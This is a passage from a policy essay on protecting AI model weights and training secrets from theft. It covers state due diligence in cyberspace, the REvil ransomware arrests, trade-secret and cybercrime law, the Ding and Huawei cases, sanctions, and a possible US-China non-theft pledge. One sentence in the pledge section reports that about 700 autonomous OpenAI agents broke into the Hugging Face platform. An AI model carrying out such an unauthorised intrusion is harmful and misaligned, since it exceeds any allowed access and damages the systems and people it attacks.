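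The United States disagrees. It told the UN in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and sense of legal obligation that customary international law requires before due diligence becomes a general duty. Britain reached a similar conclusion that year, partly because states had chosen to describe the norm as non-binding. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced, and Israel's deputy attorney general saw only voluntary cooperation. Israel's delegate argued more generally in July 2026 that rules developed for physical territory should not automatically apply to cyberspace.

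American officials may also have a practical reason for caution, since Washington, like Moscow and Beijing, would receive notices under a binding duty. Foreign intruders often route attacks through rented servers in the United States, and the norm covers activity that merely passes through a country.

China and Russia put more emphasis on new law. In the July debate, China's delegate called for a new international legal instrument and described Russia's proposed convention on information security as a very good basis for discussion, but did not mention due diligence. Russia's delegation pressed for binding agreements and a better contact directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Cuba argued that cyberspace lacks basic rules on states' due diligence and needs a treaty to set them. The Swiss delegate, speaking for 33 states, listed state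 responsibility and due diligence among five areas for structured discussion and acknowledged that important questions about applying the law remained open.

Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that most countries have recognised the principle. That is probably right, but a government can recognise a principle without accepting that other states may take countermeasures if it fails to follow that principle. Some of the most capable cyber powers have expressly declined to treat the duty as binding, which makes it harder to show that a general custom exists.

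Academic lawyers are more willing to call the duty binding. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by independent experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists due diligence as a rule. The experts, led by the American scholar Michael Schmitt, thought a state must act against an operation from its territory if the operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences for it. They treated a government as knowing about an operation if it should have known. However, most of them rejected a duty to take general preventive measures, so a state that has not heard of a particular operation does not have to look for one.

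Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argue in *"Cyber Due Diligence"* (2021) that due diligence is a standard of care attached to several older duties, which apply to new technology unless states agree otherwise. These include the *Corfu Channel* duty, the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, and duties under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. They therefore consider it a mistake to ask whether a special cyber rule of due diligence exists. If they are right, the American demand for specifically cyber practice is misplaced. But a victim still has to show that one of the older duties covers the act in question, which is difficult for stolen secrets.

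### Does the duty cover theft?

The main objection to this view is that the norm, read literally, does not apply to intruders who act on their own. Under the norm, a state should not knowingly allow "internationally wrongful acts" from its territory. In the International Law Commission's articles, an act is internationally wrongful only if it is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. A freelancer who breaks into an AI developer's network for his own profit commits a crime under national law, but his act is not attributable to any state.

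Some lawyers avoid this result by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if the host state had committed it. For theft of secrets, the answer is uncertain. No general treaty prohibits espionage in peacetime, nearly all capable states practise it, and the Tallinn experts concluded that cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might. The 2015 pledge is not legally binding. China or the United States would therefore not clearly break international law by copying a company's files, so neither clearly has a legal duty to stop a private person from doing the same.

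In July 2026, the South African delegate defined a wrongful act as one attributable to a state, and then said it followed that a notified state must act against "harmful activity". That conclusion is broader than the definition, because much harmful activity is not attributable to a state.

One reply is that the UN experts plainly had private people in mind. In 2021 their group wrote that a state should not permit "another State or non-State actor" to commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory. If only states can commit such acts, the mention of non-state actors would cover only unusual cases, such as a contractor working for one country from another, where the first country's responsibility makes the act wrongful. The language is too general for so narrow a purpose, so the experts were probably using the legal term loosely. Estonia quoted the companion sentence on non-state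 actors in its own legal position, which the NATO-accredited centre CCDCOE reproduces in *National position of Estonia (2021)*.

The older law also covers more than the norm does. The 1949 judges referred to acts contrary to other states' rights, and they held Albania responsible without finding that any state had laid the mines. But the victim's government still has to name the right that the thief infringed. It could argue that an intrusion into a computer on its territory violates its sovereignty. France takes a similarly broad view of sovereignty, while Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. The sovereignty argument is much stronger when an intruder shuts down a hospital than when he copies a file and leaves every system running.

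Coco and de Souza Dias offer the most ambitious reply. They argue that the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm applies even when the harmful act is lawful, so it would not matter that espionage is permitted. The Canadian smelter, for example, was a lawful business. But this duty grew out of pollution cases, and the International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles on the subject to activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. Losing a trade secret can cost a company billions of dollars without physically damaging anything. A court might extend the duty to economic loss, but none has done so for a theft of secrets.

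These replies make a reasonable case that existing law covers destructive attacks by private groups, but they are less convincing for the quiet copying that threatens AI developers. Governments could close the gap by agreeing to replace the reference to wrongful acts with an explicit reference to trade secret theft, and to act when notified of it. The cooperation clauses that accompanied the 2015 pledge partly did this. Treaties that require states to criminalize hacking are another option, and they do not depend on whether the act is wrongful between states.

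### Ransomware and Russia

The best-known attempt to hold a government to this expectation concerned ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 the group DarkSide forced Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast, to shut down for several days. Weeks later another group, REvil, disrupted the meat company JBS. President Joe Biden said he did not believe the Russian government was behind the pipeline attack but had strong reason to believe the criminals lived in Russia.

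Biden met President Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021. He gave Putin a list of sixteen kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits, and told reporters afterwards that responsible countries need to act against ransomware criminals on their territory. The two agreed that experts would discuss what was off limits and follow up on particular cases. Putin complained that Washington had left dozens of Russian requests about cyberattacks unanswered.

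REvil attacked again on 2 July, using software from the American company Kaseya to reach as many as 1,500 businesses. A week later Biden telephoned Putin and told reporters that he expected Russia to act against ransomware operations from its soil "even though it's not sponsored by the state", provided the United States supplied enough information about who was responsible. His demand matched the 2021 UN formula in almost every respect, since it involved notice, a private group and a request for reasonable action. But the demand was political, and his government did not accept that due diligence was a legal duty.

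In September 2021 the deputy director of the FBI, Paul Abbate, said there was no indication that Moscow had cracked down. On 14 January 2022 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) announced that it had searched 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected members of REvil. It said it had acted on an American request and had seized more than 426 million roubles and twenty luxury cars. A senior American official welcomed the arrests and said that one of the detained men was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

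Russian troops were already massing on Ukraine's border, and the full-scale invasion began on 24 February. In April a senior official of Russia's Security Council said Washington had closed the channel on cybersecurity. Russian prosecutors went ahead without American help, on much narrower charges than the extortion that had prompted the request. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years, mainly for dealing in stolen payment-card data. Four others received five-year sentences in June 2025, but the court released them for time already served.

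In October 2021, Polish police acting at American request arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member of REvil who had carried out the Kaseya attack, as he was crossing into Poland. Poland extradited him, and in May 2024 an American court sentenced him to more than thirteen years in prison. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so the men arrested in January 2022 did not face that risk in Russia.

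By searching 25 addresses in one operation, Russia's security service showed that it can find a ransomware group when its leaders want it to. The raids do not show that Russia could stop every hacker, but they make it hard to attribute its earlier inaction to a lack of means.

The Russian government's willingness to act is harder to judge. The FSB made the arrests seven months after the Geneva summit, while Moscow was also negotiating with Washington over Ukraine. Some observers thought the arrests were meant to show the United States what cooperation could bring, or what it might lose. The government could equally have acted because REvil had become an embarrassment. In either case, the arrests resulted from a political calculation that could change, and Russia had no settled practice of answering notices.

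American leverage also depended on the relationship. Before the invasion, Biden could offer talks and threaten consequences, and his government had begun acting directly by charging suspects, recovering ransom payments and helping to disrupt REvil's servers. After February 2022, the United States and its allies imposed such sweeping sanctions over the war that a further penalty for sheltering hackers would have added little. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted to share evidence with the other. A binding duty would have given Washington a clearer legal complaint, but it would not have restored the exchange of evidence that the prosecutions needed. China's uneven responses to American requests in 2015 and 2017 also suggest that political conditions matter.

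A theft of AI secrets would probably be a harder case than REvil. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to their victims, so a government knows of the crime at once and can quickly start tracing it. They also bring their host country little besides money and diplomatic trouble. A thief who copies training methods may go unnoticed for months, and companies in the host country may benefit from the stolen methods. Its government then has a reason to investigate slowly, and its reluctance may be hard to prove if all it does openly is acknowledge receiving the notice.

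## The view that criminal and trade law must do the work

Russia's arrest of the REvil suspects depended on a political decision that its leaders could reverse. On a third view, governments should instead commit to laws that prosecutors and victims can use directly against the thief. A prosecutor who charges a private hacker with theft doesn't have to show that any official ordered it, knew about it or ignored a notice. Unlike the 2015 pledge, the same laws can also apply to a company that knowingly takes a stolen secret.

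Governments have already agreed to much of this in two trade agreements and two cybercrime treaties, though not all of these require them to punish anyone.

### Trade agreements

The TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, binds China, the United States and nearly every other trading country. Under Article 39, people and companies must have "the possibility of preventing" others from acquiring, disclosing or using their trade secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote extends the rule to third parties who acquire a secret knowing that it was obtained dishonestly, or who are grossly negligent in not knowing. A company that buys an AI developer's training notes from a hacker should therefore face a claim even if it had no part in the break-in.

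Article 39 of the WTO's TRIPS agreement requires countries to give the owner of a stolen trade secret a remedy, which can be an ordinary lawsuit, but doesn't require them to punish the thief. Article 61 requires criminal penalties only for wilful trademark counterfeiting and commercial-scale copyright piracy. If a country's law falls short, another government can complain to the WTO. But the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a government that loses can stall by appealing.

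The United States and China went further in the "Phase One" trade deal they signed on 15 January 2020. Both promised that any person or company could be liable for misappropriating a trade secret. China also agreed to apply its unfair-competition law to individuals and groups as well as businesses, and to list electronic intrusion among the prohibited methods. China had already made most of these changes in April 2019.

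The Phase One deal also makes lawsuits easier to win. The owner of a secret normally has to prove the theft, which is hard when the evidence is on a rival's computers. Under the deal, the owner need only produce initial evidence, for example that the rival had access to the secret and is using materially the same information. The rival then has to show that it did not steal the secret. An AI developer may struggle to produce even this initial evidence, because it usually cannot see the training code behind a competitor's model.

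Both countries must apply criminal penalties to wilful theft of secrets, and China's must cover electronic intrusion. Chinese police could previously turn a case away unless the owner showed "great loss". China agreed to count the cost of repairing and securing computer systems as a loss, and later to drop any requirement that owners establish actual losses before an investigation can start. This matters for model weights because a developer whose files were recently copied may not yet have lost any customers. China's amended criminal code, in force since March 2021, refers to "serious circumstances" instead of "great loss". Chinese courts still use a threshold of 300,000 yuan (roughly $40,000), but if the thief has not yet used the secret, they can count a reasonable licence fee towards it, and the fee for a leading AI model would easily exceed that amount.

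Phase One has no independent panel to settle disputes. If talks fail, the complaining government may suspend some of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure. If the other side thinks the complaining government acted in bad faith, its only remedy is to withdraw from the deal.

### The two cybercrime treaties

Although neither cybercrime treaty contains an offence of stealing trade secrets, both require their members to criminalise breaking into computers. A prosecutor can therefore charge an intruder who copies model weights without having to argue about whether the weights are a trade secret or who benefited. Trade secret law has to cover insiders who misuse their access, because an engineer who downloads files with a valid password may not have accessed anything "without right". The US Supreme Court took a similar view of the main American hacking statute in 2021.

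The older treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, has been in force since 2004 and has about eighty members, including the United States but not China or Russia. Members must make companies liable when a manager commits an offence under the treaty for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision lets an employee do so. They must also be able to preserve computer data quickly at another member's request and keep a contact point open around the clock. A member that refuses to extradite a suspect solely because he is its citizen must, if asked, submit the case to its own prosecutors and report the result.

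The UN Convention against Cybercrime has similar rules and is open to every country. It also requires members to share electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, which would include serious trade secret theft by an insider. Critics object to this requirement because a government could use the treaty to pursue dissidents. One critic told SC Media that some countries punish peaceful speech or protest that severely.

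The UN treaty's article on laundering comes closest to covering someone who receives a stolen secret. It requires members, subject to the basic concepts of their legal systems, to criminalise acquiring or using property that a person knows to be the proceeds of one of the treaty's offences. The treaty defines property to include intangible assets, so a prosecutor could argue that stolen model weights qualify. But many legal systems do not treat information as property, and no court has ruled on the point under this treaty.

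The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and by early December 2026, 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists the three as Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam in its entry *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. All three have opted out of the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice.

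China signed the UN Cybercrime Convention on 25 October 2025, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. The United States has not signed. A State Department spokesperson said that month that the country "continues to review the treaty", according to Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025), and Just Security considered the Trump administration unlikely to ratify it. So no treaty devoted to cybercrime currently binds both countries.

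Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China wants to extend the UN treaty with a supplementary protocol that includes intellectual property offences. China's proposal would also allow companies to be held liable for providing technical support or payment services when they knew or should have known that criminals were using them. The European Union wants any new offences to be narrow and specific to cyberspace, and Britain first wants evidence that existing treaties leave a gap. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate a protocol.

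### Theft for a government and theft for a rival

The US federal criminal code has two trade secret offences, sections 1831 and 1832. China's criminal code also has two, but divides them differently.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove beyond the theft itself | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| US, section 1831 | The defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one | 15 years |
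| US, section 1832 | The defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer | 10 years |
| China, Article 219 | The circumstances were serious | 10 years |
| China, Article 219-1 | The defendant acted for an organisation or person outside China | 15 years |

The Chinese offence that resembles section 1831 applies when the recipient of the secrets is foreign, whether a government or a private company. It is designed to stop secrets from leaving China, so a Chinese company that stole from an American developer for its own use would instead fall under Article 219.

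Someone who receives, buys or possesses a secret knowing that it is stolen can be guilty of either American offence. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, sets this out for section 1831, and section 1832 has the same wording. Section 1831 also treats a company that a foreign government substantially owns or controls as an arm of that government, whereas the international rules on state responsibility treat most state-owned companies as separate from the state.

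The prosecution of Linwei Ding shows how much the choice between the two matters. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centres. From spring 2022 to spring 2023 he copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. A Chinese start-up had offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large AI models. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly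 before resigning.

Prosecutors charged him twice for each of seven categories of secret, once under each section. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

The judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled before the trial that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. But prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended or knew when he committed it. Their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023, about five months after the last uploads. They argued that he had planned this since May 2022. Chhabria found it "very hard" to infer his intent in April from what he did in the autumn. The December download came after that evidence, but prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as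 a separate theft.

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria threw out the seven convictions for economic espionage but left the seven for theft of trade secrets in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he meant to help a government.

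Section 1831 can support a conviction. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiring to commit economic espionage (Second Circuit, 2024).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports $2,500. Ding is appealing.

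The case is good evidence for relying on ordinary theft law. Section 1832 applied even though Ding used only systems he was allowed to use. Nobody proved a link to the Chinese state, so China could not have broken the 2015 pledge on these facts. However, the sentence was light, given that each count carried up to ten years. American police could also arrest Ding only because he was in the United States, and hackers are often abroad.

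### A theft that crosses a border

Suppose a company in country A pays a freelancer to break into an AI developer in country B and copy its training notes. The freelancer works through a rented server in a third country. Both A and B have laws against hacking and trade secret theft, so in theory the developer is well protected.

The police in B need the server's records before the hosting company deletes them. If B and the third country both belong to the Budapest Convention, the police can have the data preserved for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request for it. The committee that oversees the convention found in 2014 that answers to such requests normally took six to 24 months.

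The evidence that the company ordered the theft is in A, on the company's computers and in its bank records. If A is China and B is the United States, a bilateral agreement on legal assistance has allowed B to request such evidence since 2001. But either government may refuse a request for reasons such as its sovereignty or security, and a 2018 Chinese law forbids anyone in China, including a willing employee, from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval.

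Country A may also insist on dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. A break-in will usually meet this test. It should not matter that A has no offence called economic espionage, because the test concerns the conduct, not the name of the offence. A buyer who should have known that the notes were stolen, but did not, is a harder case because China's criminal provision requires actual knowledge. Distillation is also harder, since countries may not agree that training on another model's outputs is a crime.

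If the police in B identify the freelancer and the managers, they still have to arrest them. China does not extradite its own citizens, and it has no extradition treaty with the United States. A suspect is safe from extradition while he stays at home, but some suspects travel, and Italy extradited one of them, the accused hacker Xu Zewei. Under either cybercrime treaty, A would have to pass the case to its own prosecutors if B asked, but they may decide that the evidence is too weak or fail to win a conviction.

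That leaves A's own police and courts. They may be reluctant to act against a local employer, and the developer will have to describe its secrets in some detail to prove that the company stole them. Still, Chinese courts can award large sums for stolen trade secrets. In June 2024 China's Supreme People's Court ordered the carmaker WM Motor to pay its competitor Geely about 640 million yuan for using stolen electric-car technology. Both companies were Chinese, though, so the judgment does not show how Chinese courts would treat a foreign AI developer.

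The developer can also sue or press for charges in B, which works best if the company does business there. On 24 November 2026, a New York jury convicted the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on ten of twelve counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, but not on racketeering, the most serious charge, according to Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*. Huawei says prosecutors built a false story out of isolated misconduct by a few employees, and it will appeal. Chinese officials accused the United States of "economic bullying". No individual stood trial. Prosecutors announced the first charges in early 2019, and the court will not sentence the company until September 2027.

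American prosecutors had less success in an older case, in which they accused a group of Chinese steel companies of stealing DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. A court had already sent the California engineer who sold them the method to prison. The Justice Department dropped the case against the companies after about fifteen years, a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*.

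### Sanctions and import bans

The United States has begun to punish foreign beneficiaries of trade secret theft without a trial, because trials so often stall. *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that lawsuits and prosecutions tend to fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, requires sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens the country's security or economy.

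The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, against a Russian broker called Operation Zero that sells hacking tools to customers including the Russian government. The tools included eight that an employee had stolen from an American defence contractor, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The Treasury sanctioned the broker the same day under the April 2015 executive order, Baker McKenzie reported. Neither step required proof that Russia had directed the theft. Such sanctions could therefore apply to anyone who trades in stolen secrets, including a speculative contractor whose government customers deny involvement.

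The second known use concerned Ding. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor in start-ups. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Two months earlier a judge had found no adequate proof that Ding meant to help China's government. The act doesn't require that proof, because benefiting a private company is enough. The measure will hurt a fund that wants American money much more than one that raises all its money in China.

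Sanctions are fast, but they are imposed without a fair hearing. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department cut off the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua from American technology after the American chipmaker Micron accused it of using stolen memory designs. Jinhua's plans for mass production soon collapsed. In February 2024 an American judge acquitted it of the theft. China can also retaliate, and a 2021 law allows it to act against people and organisations that help carry out foreign sanctions.

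Import bans involve a hearing and target the product. Under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the US International Trade Commission can keep out goods made with stolen secrets. In 2011 an appeals court upheld a ban on railway wheels from the Chinese manufacturer TianRui, even though the theft had taken place entirely in China. But in 2015 the same court held that the commission's power covers only physical articles, not data sent electronically. A ban could therefore keep out a robot built with stolen methods, but it could not prevent Americans from using a chatbot that runs on stolen weights in a foreign data centre.

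### If the laws exist, why does theft continue?

TRIPS and the American offences date from the 1990s, and companies have kept stealing secrets since. A sceptic could fairly conclude that more laws of this kind will not protect AI developers. Most of these laws also apply after someone has already copied the secret.

Supporters of the legal approach can reply that the laws limit what a company can do openly with a stolen secret. A manufacturer wants to sell products, attract investors and license its technology abroad, and a victim can use the law to interfere with each of these. When Cisco's source code turned up in Huawei's routers more than twenty years ago, Huawei recalled the routers it had sold in the United States and offered customers Cisco ones instead, according to its lawyer. Motorola won a case against the Chinese radio maker Hytera, which had hired engineers who brought thousands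 of Motorola's files with them. In 2024 an American appeals court allowed Motorola to claim Hytera's profits from sales around the world, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. A thief who expects to lose such profits has less reason to steal, and a buyer who expects sanctions will pay less for the files.

This reply is good for companies that need foreign customers or capital, but weaker for those that do not. Huawei has kept growing elsewhere although the United States, Britain and Canada have restricted its equipment. The reply also works less well for AI than for radios or wheels. Motorola could examine a Hytera radio, but a company can run a stolen model on its own servers, or use stolen training methods to build a new one, without selling anything that contains the original files. Criminals who want a ransom do not need to sell a product, and an intelligence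 agency that buys the weights does not need investors.

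## The case for and against a narrow pledge on AI secrets

Laws that might deter a company hardly affect an intelligence agency that steals model weights, because the agency has no customers or investors to lose. Only its own government can order it to stop. Governments could promise to give that order in a new non-theft pledge limited to AI secrets, meaning the weights a developer keeps private and the methods used to make them.

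No government appears to have made a narrow pledge on AI secrets. The 2015 pledge and the G20 version cover these secrets in principle, because weights and training methods are confidential business information. But they apply only if the thief means to help a company. President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Neither China's list of results from September nor its account of the November meeting contains anything about theft.

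### What the 2026 talks settled

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to the subject after the May meeting. He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Bessent could have meant stealing the weights or merely using the models, and a best practice is advice rather than a promise. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was less specific, confirming that the leaders had agreed to hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

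American officials then hoped for a separate round of AI talks before Xi came to Washington. They wanted a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Instead they had to fit AI into trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. At those talks, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

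Asia Times (2026) expected the protection of intellectual property to be near the top of the September summit's agenda, but it is not among the eight results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In the seventh, the governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains the same two commitments in nearly the same words, but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, instead of "AI".

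Another item on the Chinese list records that the two countries' law enforcement agencies had recently worked together on drug cases and caught dozens of suspects. The two governments can evidently put cooperation against private criminals in writing when they want to, but China's list has no similar item on the theft of AI secrets.

When the governments announced the incident channel, it was not clear which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The theft of a model that is good at hacking could well qualify, but the published wording does not oblige a government that receives an alert to act on it.

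Officials described the November meeting in stronger terms. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. It reports that Xi called on both countries to communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

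Remarks like these can't replace a pledge. In 2015 both governments published the same sentence, so an accuser could quote it back to them. The outcomes they published in September 2026 contain nothing comparable for an American official to quote when accusing China of stealing model weights. Officials can also change their minds about what they have only said aloud. On 24 September, eight weeks before the reported agreement on guardrails, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

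### The case for a pledge

States are the most dangerous thieves of AI secrets. An intelligence service can spend years on one target, recruit an employee, or tamper with equipment on its way to a data centre, and it doesn't have to make a profit. A well-run developer can hope to keep out a criminal gang but would struggle against a determined major intelligence service. A pledge that governments kept would therefore help most against the intruders whom a company's own defences are least likely to stop.

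However, AI is narrowing the gap between states and everyone else. Kyle Chan, writing in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, warns that small groups may now have abilities once limited to armies and large states. One reason is that hundreds or thousands of AI agents can look for security holes at the same time. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents acting autonomously broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. As such tools spread, a pledge about government conduct will cover a smaller share of the danger.

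A promise not to steal also looks easier to accept than a limit on development. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". To reach such an agreement, the two governments would first have to agree on how to measure a model's capabilities. Under a non-theft pledge, each country could still build whatever it can on its own.

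A pledge on theft is less promising than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Supporters of modest agreements often cite that agreement, which was short and not binding but came when the two governments agreed on little else. As MacCarthy and Schonander observe, neither country's nuclear restraint depended on the other's, because each thought it was a good idea regardless. A government that gains from stealing has no such reason to stop. It would benefit most if it went on stealing while the other side kept the pledge.

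A pledge on weights would also mostly protect American companies. Chinese developers have training methods and unreleased models to protect, but they publish the weights of almost all their models, which leaves less for an American agency to steal. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return. According to Roytburg, one of Xi's main requests in September was for looser controls on chip exports. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators had kept that subject out of the New York talks.

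Both governments have reason to keep powerful models away from criminals, who could use them against either country's banks or power grids. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, calls preventing such harm "not a concession to geopolitical rivals" but a matter of shared security. A non-theft pledge would help a little, because every copy a government steals is one more that criminals could find, but it would do nothing to stop criminals from stealing the original. Qi thinks governance "cannot rely solely on state-to-state commitments" and has to involve companies and researchers.

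Beijing's fear of leaked weights may also be limited, since Chinese developers already let anyone download the weights of most of their models. Beijing probably worries more about the few models that are best at hacking than about weights in general.

Even if both governments wanted to keep AI secrets from private thieves, they would need some influence over the companies that might use what was stolen. Charlie Andrade, an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, argues in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), an essay on UC San Diego's China Focus blog, that they still have it. Perhaps two dozen organisations in the two countries hold the frontier chips, computing power and model weights, and Andrade considers all of them close to the state. American tariffs on China failed partly because thousands of companies found ways to reroute their trade, but a government can summon the heads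 of twenty laboratories. Andrade thinks a rule negotiated now will bind these organisations but one negotiated in five years may not, because AI companies are expanding abroad and powerful models that anyone can download are spreading.

The essay is about safety rules, and its argument applies only partly to theft. A person who steals weights need not work for a laboratory, and a government cannot summon every hacker in the country. The argument applies better to the buyers of stolen secrets. Anyone with a few expensive servers can run a stolen model, but only a company with a great deal of computing power can offer it to millions of customers or use stolen training methods to build its successor. A government that watches two dozen companies is therefore watching most of the largest potential buyers.

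Andrade may overstate how closely American developers follow their government. In February 2026 the White House told federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to let the government use them for every lawful purpose.

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the US-China dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties or non-state actors. A red line implies some response when a government crosses it, which the 2015 pledge lacked. Because Triolo's list also includes private use of AI, an agreement based on it could cover more than a promise about state agencies would. But the negotiators would still have to decide whether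 a government crosses the line on model theft when a company on its territory steals a model, or only when its own officials do.

### The case against

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, advised Washington before the May summit to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* argues that when governments can't verify compliance, an agreement constrains the honest party and gives the cheat an advantage.

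R Street relies on two historical examples. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. When Japan pulled out of the treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, the others had spent years designing their navies around the rules. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, and the countries that complied did not see the cheating.

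This is a strong argument against the limits on AI development that R Street discusses, but a weaker one against a promise not to steal. A country that honours a limit on development may end up with worse models than a country that cheats, whereas one that honours a non-theft pledge can keep improving its own models and loses only what it would have learned by stealing.

Parts of the warning still apply. Because a copied file is hard to notice, a party that cheats can seem honest for months. AI developers might also repeat the navies' mistake by spending less on security because they expect the other side to keep the pledge. If they maintain their defences despite the pledge, they lose little when the other side cheats.

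MacCarthy and Schonander object for a different reason. They think the next phase of talks cannot achieve red lines of the kind Triolo suggests. They propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks, such as AI-assisted hacking, weapons development and faulty code in critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim at a treaty "or even shared norms", and would postpone red lines until the two governments have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

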